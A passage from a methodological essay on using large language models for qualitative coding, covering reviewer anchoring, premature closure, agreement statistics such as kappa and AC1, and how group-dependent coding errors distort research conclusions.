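| Expert | Kappa with GPT-4, unaided | Kappa with GPT-4, aided | Words per minute, unaided | Words per minute, aided |
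|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | not counted (interrupted) | not counted (interrupted) |

Expert 3 worked almost four times as fast with suggestions but agreed with GPT-4 hardly more than before, so speed is not a reliable sign of deference. Expert 4 moved from weak agreement to very strong agreement. The interviews also differed, so some of each change may be due to the text. Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value, but they calculated it from many paragraphs coded by only four people, so it is weak evidence about experts in general. The study does show that experts can still be anchored by suggestions.

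GPT-4 also appeared more accurate when the experts had seen its assignments. Its average precision rose from 44% to 71%, and its average recall from 58% to 80%. Those averages correspond to an F1 of about 0.50 and 0.75, an increase similar to the one among online annotators.

### Researchers who rewrote the model's codes

A newer study is more encouraging. In *Human–AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis*, Nyaaba, Min and colleagues (2026) followed three experienced researchers who used a customised GPT to code interviews about teacher education in Ghana, a setting all three knew well. The researchers modified, deleted and rejected the tool's codes, inserted their own, and commented on its work. They often objected that the tool had taken a remark too literally, or had lost the emotion or the institutional context. They trusted codes in the participants' own words more than the tool's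 abstractions.

These researchers didn't accept every code the AI suggested. But the study was about how people revise AI codes, and revising them was the researchers' assigned role, so they had more reason to look for faults than someone with a deadline. No one coded the same transcripts without the tool, so we can see what the researchers changed, but not which codes they would have written from the transcripts alone.

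Researchers can also edit a model's codes and still be anchored by them. A researcher who changes "accountability anxiety" to "fear of being blamed for lost data" has improved the label, but she might never have considered that the nurse was proud of her responsibility. The aided experts in Choi and colleagues' study also edited GPT-4's list. Adding a new code is better evidence of independence than rewording an existing one, so counting additions would be more informative than counting all edits.

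*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a rare report of an LLM's labels influencing a researcher. She had read all the responses and coded 400 of them in her own terms before the team used an LLM. She later applied the final codebook after seeing the LLM's labels, and noticed that they had made her more sensitive to one category, "Obedient". She and a second annotator, who hadn't seen the labels, agreed at a kappa of 0.49, and human–LLM agreement on the same sample was 0.55. That gap is too small to demonstrate anchoring, but her account suggests that knowing the data beforehand doesn't fully protect an analyst from a model's influence.

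None of these 2026 projects randomly assigned experts to code with or without a current model's suggestions. Ngo and colleagues came close to a useful design by comparing manual and model-assisted coding, but they studied trust and users' experience of the tool, not how far each person's codes moved towards the model's.

As models improve, more of their suggestions will be right, so more of the reliance on them will be justified. But Beck and colleagues cite evidence that automation bias grows when a system has performed well, and that users rely on a system more when they see its strengths before its weaknesses. Suppose a weak model makes 40 errors in 100 labels and a reviewer catches 30 of them, while a strong model makes 5 and the reviewer, who has relaxed, catches 1. The strong model leaves 4 errors instead of 10, so the data is better, even though the reviewer now catches a fifth of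 the errors instead of three quarters. The remaining errors are a serious problem if all four come from misreading the same small group of participants, but not if they are scattered.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The most obvious remedy is to code before looking at the model's output, and the usability experiments that Wang and Kuang draw on support that order. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelling what people's remarks reveal about them recorded a judgement before they saw the model's. Late suggestions can still be useful, since the model caught some things the annotators had missed, such as an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian. The project did not compare this order with the reverse, so it can't show how much anchoring the delay prevented.

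Coding before seeing the model's codes can also fail if the reviewer treats her own codes as a draft and replaces them whenever the model disagrees. If she keeps both versions and records a reason for each change, others can at least see how often she did this.

Schroeder and colleagues propose offering several suggestions instead of one, which sounds promising, but they did not test it. The *CoAIcoder* experiment gives some reason for doubt. Its tool offered up to five codes at a time, and pairs with a shared source still produced fewer distinct codes in the first phase. Five options from one source may keep the reviewer within one way of interpreting the data. Alternatives would probably help more if they conflicted, for example "fear of blame" and "pride in responsibility", but that is a guess.

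Showing reviewers a model's uncertainty can increase automation bias. Gao and colleagues displayed a confidence score beside each suggestion, and one participant described incorporating high-scoring codes "subconsciously". Another felt biased by a score of 0.9. The score measured how closely the classifier matched the passage to a code, not the probability that a careful reader would accept the code. Even if the score were an accurate probability, a wrong code with a high score could still mislead the reviewer.

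Uncertainty may be more useful for deciding which passages people should code without help. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where different LLMs mostly gave the same label, and much less often on texts where the LLMs disagreed. A team could have people code the disputed texts before seeing the models' labels. Another way to find hard cases, described in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026), is to let LLM coders mark a passage "Undecidable". Both methods miss passages that every model mislabels in the same way.

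The best protection against circular validation is a random sample that people code without seeing the model's labels. Choudhuri and colleagues built two such samples into their procedure. They tested it with current models on 256 online discussions about a programming assistant. Two researchers first coded 50 discussions with their own codes, before seeing any model output, and found no code that the models had missed. Later they applied the final codebook to 50 other discussions without seeing the models' assignments. Their agreement with the models, measured by kappa, was 0.79 for the simpler version of the procedure and 0.85 for the fuller one.

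Those scores are much better evidence than agreement with people who had reviewed the models' labels. But the researchers coded the second sample with a codebook that the models had drafted and they themselves had edited, so that sample tested whether people and models applied the codes alike, not whether these were the right codes. The first sample did address the choice of codes, but the researchers compared their codes with about 80 candidates from the models, and it is easy to find something that resembles one's own idea in a list that long. Choudhuri and colleagues also didn't run a version without the first sample, so their results can't show whether coding it reduced anchoring.

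Sample size matters for rare codes. In a sample of 20 passages from the New York data, unaided coders would be expected to apply "basing decisions on data" 0.4 times, and aided coders 1.9 times. Few teams would notice a difference between zero and two. Researchers who care about a rare code need a larger sample or an additional one that mixes passages where the model applied the code with passages where it didn't, so that coders can't guess which are which.

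A team can also make rejection easier. If a reviewer has to explain every correction but can accept a label with one click, she has a reason to accept. The team could instead let her flag a doubtful label immediately and replace it later, or ask her for a short reason for a random sample of both accepted and rejected labels. Beck and colleagues' result on required corrections supports making rejection easier, although their participants were checking numbers. Asking for reasons has less support, since a reviewer can often produce a reason for a label she has already accepted.

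## Premature closure: settling on an interpretation too early

In qualitative research, *premature closure* means settling on an interpretation before examining the alternatives and the cases that don't fit. It can happen to researchers who reject every label a model suggests, and to researchers who have never used a model. *Premature Closure of Analysis in Qualitative Research* (Inayat, Younas and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Glaser's 1978 work on grounded theory, a method in which researchers collect and analyse data at the same time and use the emerging theory to decide what to collect next.

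Researchers can settle on a theory too early by ending their interviews when more would still change it, or by ending the analysis when the data they already have would still change it. In *What Grounded Theory Is Not*, Suddaby (2006) describes papers with this problem that he reviewed for a management journal. They were well written and asked good questions, but their conclusions were obvious, such as that change is difficult or that leaders are charismatic.

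### What medicine has measured

Doctors use "premature closure" to mean failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, a review of 100 cases, found that this was the most common cause of error.

Researchers have usually inferred premature closure from the mistakes it is supposed to explain. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe it by timing 58 medical students as they read 12 case descriptions. A prominent but misleading detail appeared at the beginning of a description, at the end or not at all. For example, a man with liver cirrhosis mentioned an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier, which might lead a student to diagnose a recurrence.

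| Position of the misleading detail | Mean accuracy (0 to 1) | Share of cases with an error that matched the detail | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| End | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Students who saw the detail early spent about 11% less time on each word. Those who saw it late made nearly as many of the matching errors, but their reading time did not differ significantly from normal. People can therefore be misled without spending less time reading.

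Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that faster reading does not prove premature closure, since the students might have skimmed to confirm their first idea. The students were also told to work quickly and that first impressions are often correct, which may have exaggerated the effect.

The cases had confirmed diagnoses, but interviews have no equivalent. An analyst who settles on an interpretation early may have chosen the best one, but she can't know this because she hasn't compared it with any others.

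### How it differs from automation bias

Premature closure means that an analyst stops looking for other interpretations too early. It differs from automation bias, which concerns how much weight a person gives to a machine's suggestion. Premature closure can happen without an LLM, as in the papers that Suddaby criticises, which appeared long before chatbots could suggest themes. It also differs from anchoring, because an anchored clinician can still recover. According to *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, clinicians recover by seeking evidence for and against their first hypothesis, and premature closure cuts that search short.

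A researcher can also reject a model's theme but keep its framing. Suppose she replaces "accountability anxiety" in the tablet study with "resentment of scrutiny" because the nurses sound more annoyed than anxious. She is still explaining the second records by how individual nurses feel, so she may never ask whether the ward has a rule about who is responsible for missing data.

### Routes to early closure in LLM-led work

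In an LLM-led analysis, the model can produce a full set of themes before anyone has read the interviews closely. Each theme has a name, a description and quotations, so it looks like the result of long analysis. Inayat and colleagues list warning signs of early closure, including one-word themes and themes that merely repeat the research question. These signs are less useful for judging a model's output, because a model can write longer names and fluent descriptions when prompted, without doing any more analysis.

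The claim that LLMs make analysts settle on an interpretation too early has been argued but not yet measured. *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* warns that overreliance on automation can lead to premature closure. This is plausible, but the study was a workshop on what 25 researchers thought about using LLMs, so it could not show how often premature closure happens. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* cites premature closure as a risk identified in earlier work, but it measures only the agreement between human and model themes.

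A model can also settle on one meaning for an ambiguous remark. Hill, Keast and colleagues (2026), in *Multimorbidity and AI-enabled health and social care*, used Claude Sonnet 4 to analyse interviews about care for people with several long-term conditions. One participant said of something in the past, "you can only move forward, can't you?" Claude described this as "quiet resignation". The remark could equally have expressed acceptance or determination, and after reading the wider transcript the researchers decided that Claude had overstated the emotion. A reviewer who saw only the label and the quotation would probably have thought they matched.

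Premature closure can also affect a whole theme. The model in *LLM-TA* analysed interviews with parents of children with a congenital heart defect and produced the theme "Finding relief in a diagnosis after health crises". An expert reviewer noticed that the relief came disproportionately from a few dramatic cases of cardiac arrest, while most parents whose children had been diagnosed by chance reported more anxiety.

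The third route is to mistake a fall in the number of new codes for saturation. Suddaby complains that every manuscript he receives declares saturation as a formality, when the judgement should depend on how well developed the theory is. An automated pipeline makes saturation easier to declare, because the number of new codes can fall when the model files unfamiliar remarks under familiar codes. The ratio of unique to total codes has the same weakness. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a study of the AI systems that software developers want, required its models to use an approved codebook and let them add new codes only for problems with data quality. This is a reasonable way to apply a codebook consistently, but it means that the absence of new codes is not evidence of saturation.

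### Routes to early closure in human-led work

Writing down one's own themes before using a model protects against anchoring on the model's themes, but it also gives the researcher her own themes to defend. Once a theme has a name, a definition and six good quotations, the researcher has to undo her own work to change it. Suddaby warns that researchers who test preconceived ideas tend to "see" the categories they intended, which Glaser called forced categories, and overlook the ones that might have emerged.

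The preconceptions often come from reading. Inayat and colleagues imagine a researcher who learns from an earlier study that existential crises are linked to a lack of social support, then reports nearly the same sentence as a theme from her own interviews. Suddaby rejects the idea that anyone can start with a blank mind. He advises researchers to draw on several areas of research rather than avoid the literature, so that no single area determines what they see.

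A model can then make a weak theme look well supported, because a researcher who asks only for supporting quotations gets a one-sided sample within seconds. Inayat and colleagues consider a one-line explanation followed by four or five quotations a sign of early closure, because it leaves the interpretation to the reader. Researchers used to have to reread at least some of the data to find quotations, and might have come across a passage that didn't fit.

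### One contradictory interview, lost in two ways

Suppose the seventeenth of the twenty nurses in the tablet study says:

> I used to write it all down as well. Then a reading went missing, and they checked, and the tablet had the time I'd put it in. So that was that. I don't bother with the paper now.

The researcher claimed that nurses kept second records because they expected blame, whatever they thought of the tablet. This nurse also expected blame, but she stopped keeping a second record after the tablet's log showed she was not at fault. Her decision depended on what she thought of the tablet. If other nurses would react the same way, the hospital could start by showing them the log.

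In the LLM-led version, the model gives the passage a sensible code, "tablet record settles a dispute". The merging step then combines it with "fear of blame for lost data", since both concern records and blame, and the nurse's interview is counted as further support for "accountability anxiety". The reviewer checks her quotation and finds it genuine. A minimum-support rule could instead discard her account entirely. *To Copilot and Beyond* required support from at least three participants for any theme that only one model had proposed. This makes sense in a search for widely shared needs, but it would delete a theme based on one nurse.

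In the human-led version, the researcher drafts her theme after twelve interviews. In the seventeenth, she marks a passage "blame again" and reads on. Later she asks the model for passages in which nurses had to answer for an error. The model returns ten, including this one, and she again counts it as support for her theme.

A search for negative cases might also miss this nurse. If the researcher asks for nurses who keep second records for reasons other than blame, this nurse doesn't qualify, because she keeps none. The researcher has to split her claim into parts and look for exceptions to each. The part that fails is "whatever they thought of the tablet", so a better request would be "Find any nurse whose view of the tablet changed how she kept records. Answer 'none' if there isn't one."

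| Step | When it recovers the interview | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Flag passages that have no code | The model skipped the passage | The model coded it and then merged the code |
| List every merged or deleted code with its participants | Merging or a minimum-support rule removed the code | The first code was already too broad |
| Search for exceptions to each part of the claim | The nurse contradicts a part that the researcher wrote down | The researcher leaves that part out of the search |
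| Ask of each transcript whether it supports, contradicts or complicates the claim, with quotations | The model compares the whole story with the claim | The model sees "blame" and answers "supports" |

The tool that Nyaaba and colleagues studied could do the first of these checks. For one coder, it matched each paragraph of a transcript to the coded extracts and flagged the sections without codes. In this example it wouldn't flag the passage, because the passage has a code. Asking about each transcript separately is probably the best single check for either mode, since it doesn't depend on what happened to the codes. It would require only twenty short answers, and the researcher could reread the seventeenth interview in full.

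### Can a model reopen an analysis?

The best example, though a small one, comes from *Bridging Human and Machine Perspectives*, in which Jiang, Corrigan and colleagues studied interviews with 104 adults about the lasting effects of taking part in the arts. Two researchers and GPT-4o looked for relationships that had grown out of a shared interest in the arts. In a first set of ten segments, GPT-4o flagged an interviewee's friendship with the school janitor, which had developed through poetry. Both researchers had missed it. They disagreed at first about whether it counted, then decided that it did and widened their definition beyond friendships between young people in arts programmes.

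The model's mistakes could be useful too. It excluded two mentors who had bonded over teaching art, on the grounds that a passion for mentoring is not a passion for art. The researchers disagreed, but they had to add mentoring to the definition. On another 100 segments, GPT-4o still tended to include too much, such as a friendship from a soccer camp where the shared passion had nothing to do with art. Reading definitions generously will turn up some overlooked cases along with many that don't belong, so someone has to be willing to argue about each one. The researchers also reconsidered only what a code should cover, which is easier than reconsidering an interpretation.

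Hill and colleagues seem to offer a more ambitious example. They had 75 interviews, 40 with people living with several conditions and 35 with carers or professionals. They report that the manual analysis found repeated histories, appointments to manage and online resources to navigate, and that Claude contributed the unifying idea of "cognitive overload". If so, the model found a connection that the researchers had missed.

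However, the manual themes in the same article already include "Cognitive overload and fragmentation", and the supporting quotation, from a participant who loses track of "the appointments, the meds, the forms", expresses much the same idea. Similarly, Hill and colleagues say that the manual analysis did not emphasise power relations, yet one of its themes is "Power dynamics and communication gaps". The researchers may have named the manual themes after seeing Claude's output, or Claude's version may have differed mainly in emphasis. The article doesn't settle this. One researcher reviewed both analyses, and the team concedes that further human analysis could have produced the same framings.

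It is also unclear whether "cognitive overload" broadened the interpretation. The quotation given for Claude's version describes "click fatigue" from things popping up on a screen, which sounds more like a clinician dealing with alerts than a patient juggling appointments. Putting both under one label may hide a difference. The label is also a familiar concept from outside the data, and Inayat and colleagues treat using such concepts as themes as another sign of early closure.

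Claude also generated a rival to its own interpretation, describing the work of chasing appointments and connecting services as "invisible labour". A clinic might simplify its forms or send reminders if patients are overloaded, but hire a coordinator if they are doing unpaid coordination. Hill and colleagues report both interpretations without asking which fits better, though that comparison could have been the most useful part of the exercise.

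*Using a Large Language Model to Support Thematic Analysis of Patient Experiences* (Kivity, Barilan and colleagues, 2026) also found differences between a manual analysis and one by Claude, using interviews with 30 people who had at least two chronic illnesses. The manual analysis included faith and caring for relatives as themes, while Claude's included future planning and having multiple conditions. Claude's themes may contain more than their names suggest, but neither is obviously something the researcher had overlooked, because the interview guide asked about the future and the study required participants to have multiple conditions. The manual themes seem the more valuable additions, particularly as a third of the participants were the main carer for a family member.

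### Have negative cases and rival readings been tested?

Looking for negative cases is a long-established technique. EdTech Books lists it among the methods Lincoln and Guba recommended for making qualitative findings credible. Inayat and colleagues advise researchers to read the data thoroughly before coding and to check rival explanations before finalising a theme. They base this advice on other methodologists' writing and their own experience, not on a comparison of studies that did and didn't follow it.

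The recommendations for LLMs, including those in *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?*, are no better tested. *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* proposes a system that would detect doubtful passages and prompt AI coders to interpret them differently, but this is a design idea. Hill and colleagues looked for negative cases themselves, because they expected AI to benefit healthcare and worried that this would bias their reading. Like Yu and colleagues, they don't report what the search found. It would help if researchers at least reported how many possible negative cases a search returned, how many still counted when read in context, and which claims changed as a result.

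According to *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, several medical studies found that re-examining a first diagnosis reduced premature closure and improved accuracy, though further analysis doesn't always help. Al Essa and colleagues put more emphasis on knowledge, citing their earlier result that misleading details had no effect on doctors who knew the findings that distinguish similar diseases. An instruction to "consider alternatives" may therefore do little for an analyst who doesn't know what the alternatives would look like in an interview.

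A researcher who asks a model for three other interpretations of the tablet interviews might get "fear of blame", "defensive record-keeping" and "accountability pressure", which are the same interpretation in different words. She could instead ask for a reading that would lead the hospital to act differently, and for passages that would help decide between that reading and the original. If the nurses distrust the technology, those who have seen the tablet lose data should be the ones keeping paper records. If they fear blame, paper records should be more common where managers investigate errors harshly. She can look for both patterns in the transcripts. A model can produce a rival to almost any theme, so a rival alone is no reason to abandon the original.

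Researchers could test these remedies by borrowing Al Essa and colleagues' design. They would give analysts the same interviews, including one that contradicts the obvious theme, and randomly assign some analysts to see a model's themes first. Half of each group would also search for negative cases. The researchers could time the reading and check whether the final account addresses the contradictory interview. This would test whether seeing a model's themes first makes analysts stop sooner, and whether searching for negative cases leads them to resume the analysis.

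## Evidence on applying a fixed set of codes

Deductive coding is the easiest qualitative analysis task to score when a model does it, because each code either applies to a passage or doesn't. *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (Hill, Dahil and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the one on multimorbidity, compared people and models on deductive coding. It also tested inductive coding, with more mixed results.

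### Five coders and one focus group

The transcript came from a two-hour focus group in July 2025. Seven people with long-term health conditions discussed a proposed AI tool that would recommend physical activity. A panel of three researchers read the transcript and agreed on ten codes, such as "privacy and data concerns" and "patient expertise". Each coder then decided which of the ten codes applied to each of 124 passages, making 1,240 yes-or-no decisions.

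Two of the coders were human analysts who saw neither the panel's codes nor the models' output. The other three were ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT. QualiGPT is a set of prompts that runs on ChatGPT, so it isn't really an independent third model.

In the table, sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of the panel's codes that a coder also applied. Specificity is the share of the panel's "no" decisions for which the coder also decided "no".

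| Coder | Agreement with panel | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human analyst 1 | 91.7% | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Human analyst 2 | 93.8% | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 93.5% | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 93.8% | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| QualiGPT | 93.3% | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| *Human mean* | 92.7% | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
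| *Model mean* | 93.5% | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.98 |

Hill and colleagues conclude that the models were non-inferior to the analysts, meaning that they were not worse by more than a preset margin (0.03 on AC1). The averages are close, but the two analysts differed from each other more than the models did. Every model's kappa fell between analyst 1's (the lowest) and analyst 2's (the highest), and analyst 2 also had higher sensitivity than every model. A third analyst could easily have moved the human average in either direction.

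The low sensitivity of both groups matters more than the near-tie between them. The analysts missed 66% of what the panel had coded, and the models missed 70%. A team that relied on any one of these five coders would have missed most of the passages the panel considered relevant.

Results varied widely between codes. For the code on interactions between people and AI in healthcare, the models averaged a kappa of 0.50 and the analysts 0.11. Both did badly on the code for patients' involvement in designing the tool, where the models averaged 0.02 and the analysts 0.15. These figures are rough, because the average code applied to only about ten passages. Claude's kappa of 0.54 on fragmented care, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.85. Hill and colleagues also warn that the models may have benefited from how widely AI in healthcare is discussed.

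### Why 93% agreement can hide so many misses

The panel applied a code in only 7.8% of its decisions, or about 97 of 1,240. A coder who applied no codes would therefore have agreed with the panel 92.2% of the time, more often than analyst 1 did.

Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 use the same formula to correct for chance agreement, but they estimate that agreement differently. The counts below show the effect of this difference. They come from the models' average sensitivity and specificity, rounded, so scores calculated from them only approximate the published ones.

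| | Panel applied the code | Panel did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model applied the code | 29 | 23 | 52 |
| Model did not | 68 | 1,120 | 1,188 |
| Total | 97 | 1,143 | 1,240 |

Observed agreement is (29 + 1,120) / 1,240 = 0.927. For kappa, chance agreement is what two coders would reach if each kept to their own rate of saying "yes" but picked passages at random. The panel's rate is 0.078 and the model's is 0.042:

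chance (kappa) = 0.078 × 0.042 + 0.922 × 0.958 = 0.887

κ = (0.927 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.35

AC1 takes the average of the two rates, here 0.060, and calls it π. With two categories, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π):

chance (AC1) = 2 × 0.060 × 0.940 = 0.113

AC1 = (0.927 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) ≈ 0.92

So kappa treats nearly all of the shared "no" decisions as agreement the coders could have reached without reading, while AC1 gives credit for most of them. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports Gwet's objection that kappa's chance term can reach 1 when it should never exceed 0.5. The objection is fair if correctly leaving a passage uncoded takes skill, but in this transcript it often didn't, because most codes had nothing to do with most passages.

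Relying on AC1 is a problem here because the blank sheet would score about 0.92, the same as the human average, even though its kappa would be 0. It would very probably have passed the non-inferiority test. ChatGPT-5 was statistically superior to the analysts on AC1 (p = 0.048), although its kappa and sensitivity were both below their average. Its AC1 was higher mainly because it applied fewer codes that the panel had not applied.

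Changing the statistic can also change the label given to the level of agreement. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, the same ratings of a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, conventionally "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that these labels were made for kappa and shouldn't be used for AC1. For rare codes, it is better to publish the four counts so that readers can see the 68 misses.

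### How the panel reached its own codes

The panel's members agreed with each other far more than anyone else agreed with them. One researcher coded the transcript, a second reviewed that coding and marked disagreements, and a third settled those the first two could not resolve. Before the third stepped in, the first two agreed on 99.0% of 1,240 decisions, with a kappa of 0.93. The blinded analysts, who worked alone, reached kappas of 0.25 and 0.42 with the finished panel coding.

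One explanation is that the first coding influenced the second researcher, as a model's suggestions influence reviewers. If so, the 0.93 mostly measures acceptance.

The other explanation is that the panel knew the codebook better. Its members had written the codes together after reading the transcript, so they probably shared an understanding of "patient expertise" that the written rules didn't fully convey. The analysts had to work from the rules, and Hill and colleagues deliberately kept them unaware of the study's background.

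Both explanations are plausible, and the design can't separate them. A simple follow-up could do so by having the first two panel members code a new focus group with the same codebook, this time without seeing each other's work. A kappa near 0.9 would suggest shared knowledge, and one near 0.4 would suggest influence.

If influence explains most of the panel's agreement, the reference standard behind the other scores is close to one person's reading, and some of the "missed" passages are ones that other careful readers would leave uncoded. Hill and colleagues accept that the panel represents a consensus and not an objective truth. It would help to know how often the analysts and models agreed with one another against the panel, but the article compares each coder only with the panel.

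Human coders can also depart from their own codebook. Matveyenko and colleagues examined passages where their model disagreed with human coding. In Reddit posts, they attributed 66% of the model's apparent false positives and 74% of its apparent misses to human codes that didn't follow the written definition. In a second dataset, on sustainability, the figure for false positives was 96%. A model can therefore be marked wrong for following the codebook. But a person who departs from a definition may have noticed a flaw in it, in which case the team should rewrite it. Checking disagreements also can't reveal errors that the people and the model share.

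Sometimes the reference standard and the tool measure different things. Hutchinson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Tools With Human Coding*, had people label 400 news items and 400 tweets as positive, negative or neutral towards public health measures. All five automated tools, including ChatGPT-4 as of March 2024, had kappas below 0.5. Under the human coders' rules, an angry tweet about people who oppose vaccines counts as positive, because it supports vaccination. Some of the tools score only the tone of the words, so they would tend to call that tweet negative. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would follow the coders' rule.

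### Errors that depend on who is speaking

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether night-shift nurses fear blame more than day-shift nurses do. A model could code 95% of passages correctly and still give the wrong answer if most of its errors are in one group's passages.

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found errors of this kind. They had 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of them. Ashwin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 detailed instructions and four worked examples for each of 19 codes, and tested them on 200 interviews. For comparison, they trained a set of small classifiers on the sociologists' coding of other interviews, a method they call iQual.

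GPT-3.5 was right 90.9% of the time and iQual 96.9%, but these figures overstate how well they coded because many of the codes were rare. Average F1 was 0.41 for GPT-3.5 and 0.54 for iQual. The language models also applied most codes too often, some more than others. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while GPT-3.5 found them about 3 times as often. A reader of GPT-3.5's counts would badly underestimate how much religion mattered to these parents.

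For many codes, the language models' errors also varied with characteristics of the interviewee, such as refugee status, sex or education. With iQual, errors varied this way for only one of the 19 codes. In the sociologists' coding, refugees were more likely than hosts to express low ambitions for their child's education. That difference disappeared in GPT-3.5's coding. Instead, parents whose eldest child was a boy seemed to have lower ambitions, which the sociologists' coding did not support.

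The comparison somewhat favours iQual, because it learned from the same sociologists whose coding served as the standard. Translation may also have contributed to the uneven errors. The models worked from machine translations of Bengali transcripts, and interviews conducted in Rohingya had already been translated into Bengali. Whatever the cause, the errors fall more heavily on some speakers than on others, which makes it risky to compare counts between them.

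Models may also make more errors on longer transcripts. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) tested a newer coding system and found that correctly coded transcripts were shorter on average than incorrectly coded ones in all eight conditions, although the pattern differed between themes. If night-shift nurses give longer answers, a model might make more errors about them because of length alone.

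### How coding errors become wrong conclusions

Random errors make differences between groups look smaller than they are, even in a large sample. Ashwin and colleagues suggest that such errors do little harm when the sample is large, which is true of some totals. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a study of 10,000 patients in which a coder reads medical notes for signs of a bad reaction to a new antibiotic. They set the drug's true effect at 1.0 (in logistic regression units) and compared three imaginary coders.

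| Coder's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Mostly missed reactions in patients on the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Mostly missed reactions in the comparison group | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The second coder makes the drug look much safer than it is, and the third makes it look more dangerous. Both code far more accurately than the first coder, but the first coder's estimate is the closest to the truth.

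Yang and Wang then reanalysed two published studies. In a trial of reading lessons for young children, the estimated benefit was 0.44 when human raters scored the pupils' essays, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 when eight language models scored them. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores (0.73) did not produce the estimate closest to the human one. In a study of economic news on Russian state television, results from some models reproduced the original finding that officials got credit for good news, while results from others suggested that officials were more likely to get blamed for bad news.

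In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied the problem on a larger scale. They repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 models, and used the results to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They compared each conclusion with the one from human codes. The codes from GPT-4o, the best model, showed a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human codes showed none. They missed 32% of the differences that the human codes showed, and reversed another 4%. Baumann and colleagues put the overall risk of a wrong conclusion at 31%, giving equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human codes. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, little better than labels assigned at random (53%).

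A high coding score did not guarantee a low risk, since one task had an F1 of 0.93 and a risk of 50%. The risk also did not correlate with how well human coders agreed on a task, so a team can't infer from a high kappa among its own coders that a model will be safe.

The test is strict because it counts a conclusion as wrong whenever the model's codes move the result across the usual significance threshold. If the human codes give p = 0.04 and the model's give p = 0.06, the two results may be nearly the same. Errors were most common near the threshold but remained substantial far from it. Most of the material was tweets, news and other short texts. Many interview studies never test a hypothesis, but a claim such as "night-shift nurses mentioned blame more often" still depends on the same kind of count.

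The title refers to the further danger that a researcher can try several models and prompts and keep the one that gives the result she wants. In 94% of cases where the human codes showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) defines a coder by its model version, prompt and sampling settings together. By that definition, a researcher who rewords a prompt after seeing the results has changed coders partway through the study. Choosing the settings in advance and reporting every combination tried makes it much harder to select a coder for the result it gives.

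### What newer models change

The error rates in these studies are out of date. Ashwin and colleagues' 2023 results come from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and the newest model Baumann and colleagues tested was GPT-4o. Even the models Hill and colleagues used in October 2025 have successors. Baumann and colleagues found lower risks with larger models, though with diminishing returns, and today's models probably do better still.

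High overall accuracy can hide a large loss in one group, whichever model is used. Suppose a model gets 98% of decisions right on a code that applies to 8% of passages, and all its errors are misses. It has missed a quarter of the passages where the code applies. If half of those passages came from night-shift nurses, and so did all the missed ones, the model has missed half of what those nurses said on the subject. Overall accuracy would still be 98% if the misses were spread evenly across groups, so researchers can tell the two cases apart only by checking the errors for each group.

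The choice of model also matters. The eight models that Tamme and colleagues compared often produced different codings from the same codebook, so the codings can't all have been right.

Ashwin and colleagues suspected in 2023 that bias would persist as models improved, and argued that a team with good human codes should probably train its own small classifier. In the journal version (Ashwin and colleagues, 2025), they say only that this "may be preferable". Running a current model on the same 200 test interviews would cost little and show how much of the bias remains.

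### Correcting the totals with a hand-coded sample

A researcher can use a model's codes without assuming they are correct if she also codes a random sample by hand. Suppose a hospital collects written answers from 1,000 day-shift and 1,000 night-shift nurses, and a model applies the code "blame" to 300 answers in each group. The researcher draws 100 answers at random from each group and codes them without seeing the model's codes.

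| | Day shift | Night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Model's count in all 1,000 answers | 300 | 300 |
| Sampled answers that the model coded wrongly as "blame" | 7 | 4 |
| Sampled answers about blame that the model missed | 3 | 16 |
| Net correction in the sample | −4 | +12 |
| Net correction for all 1,000 answers | −40 | +120 |
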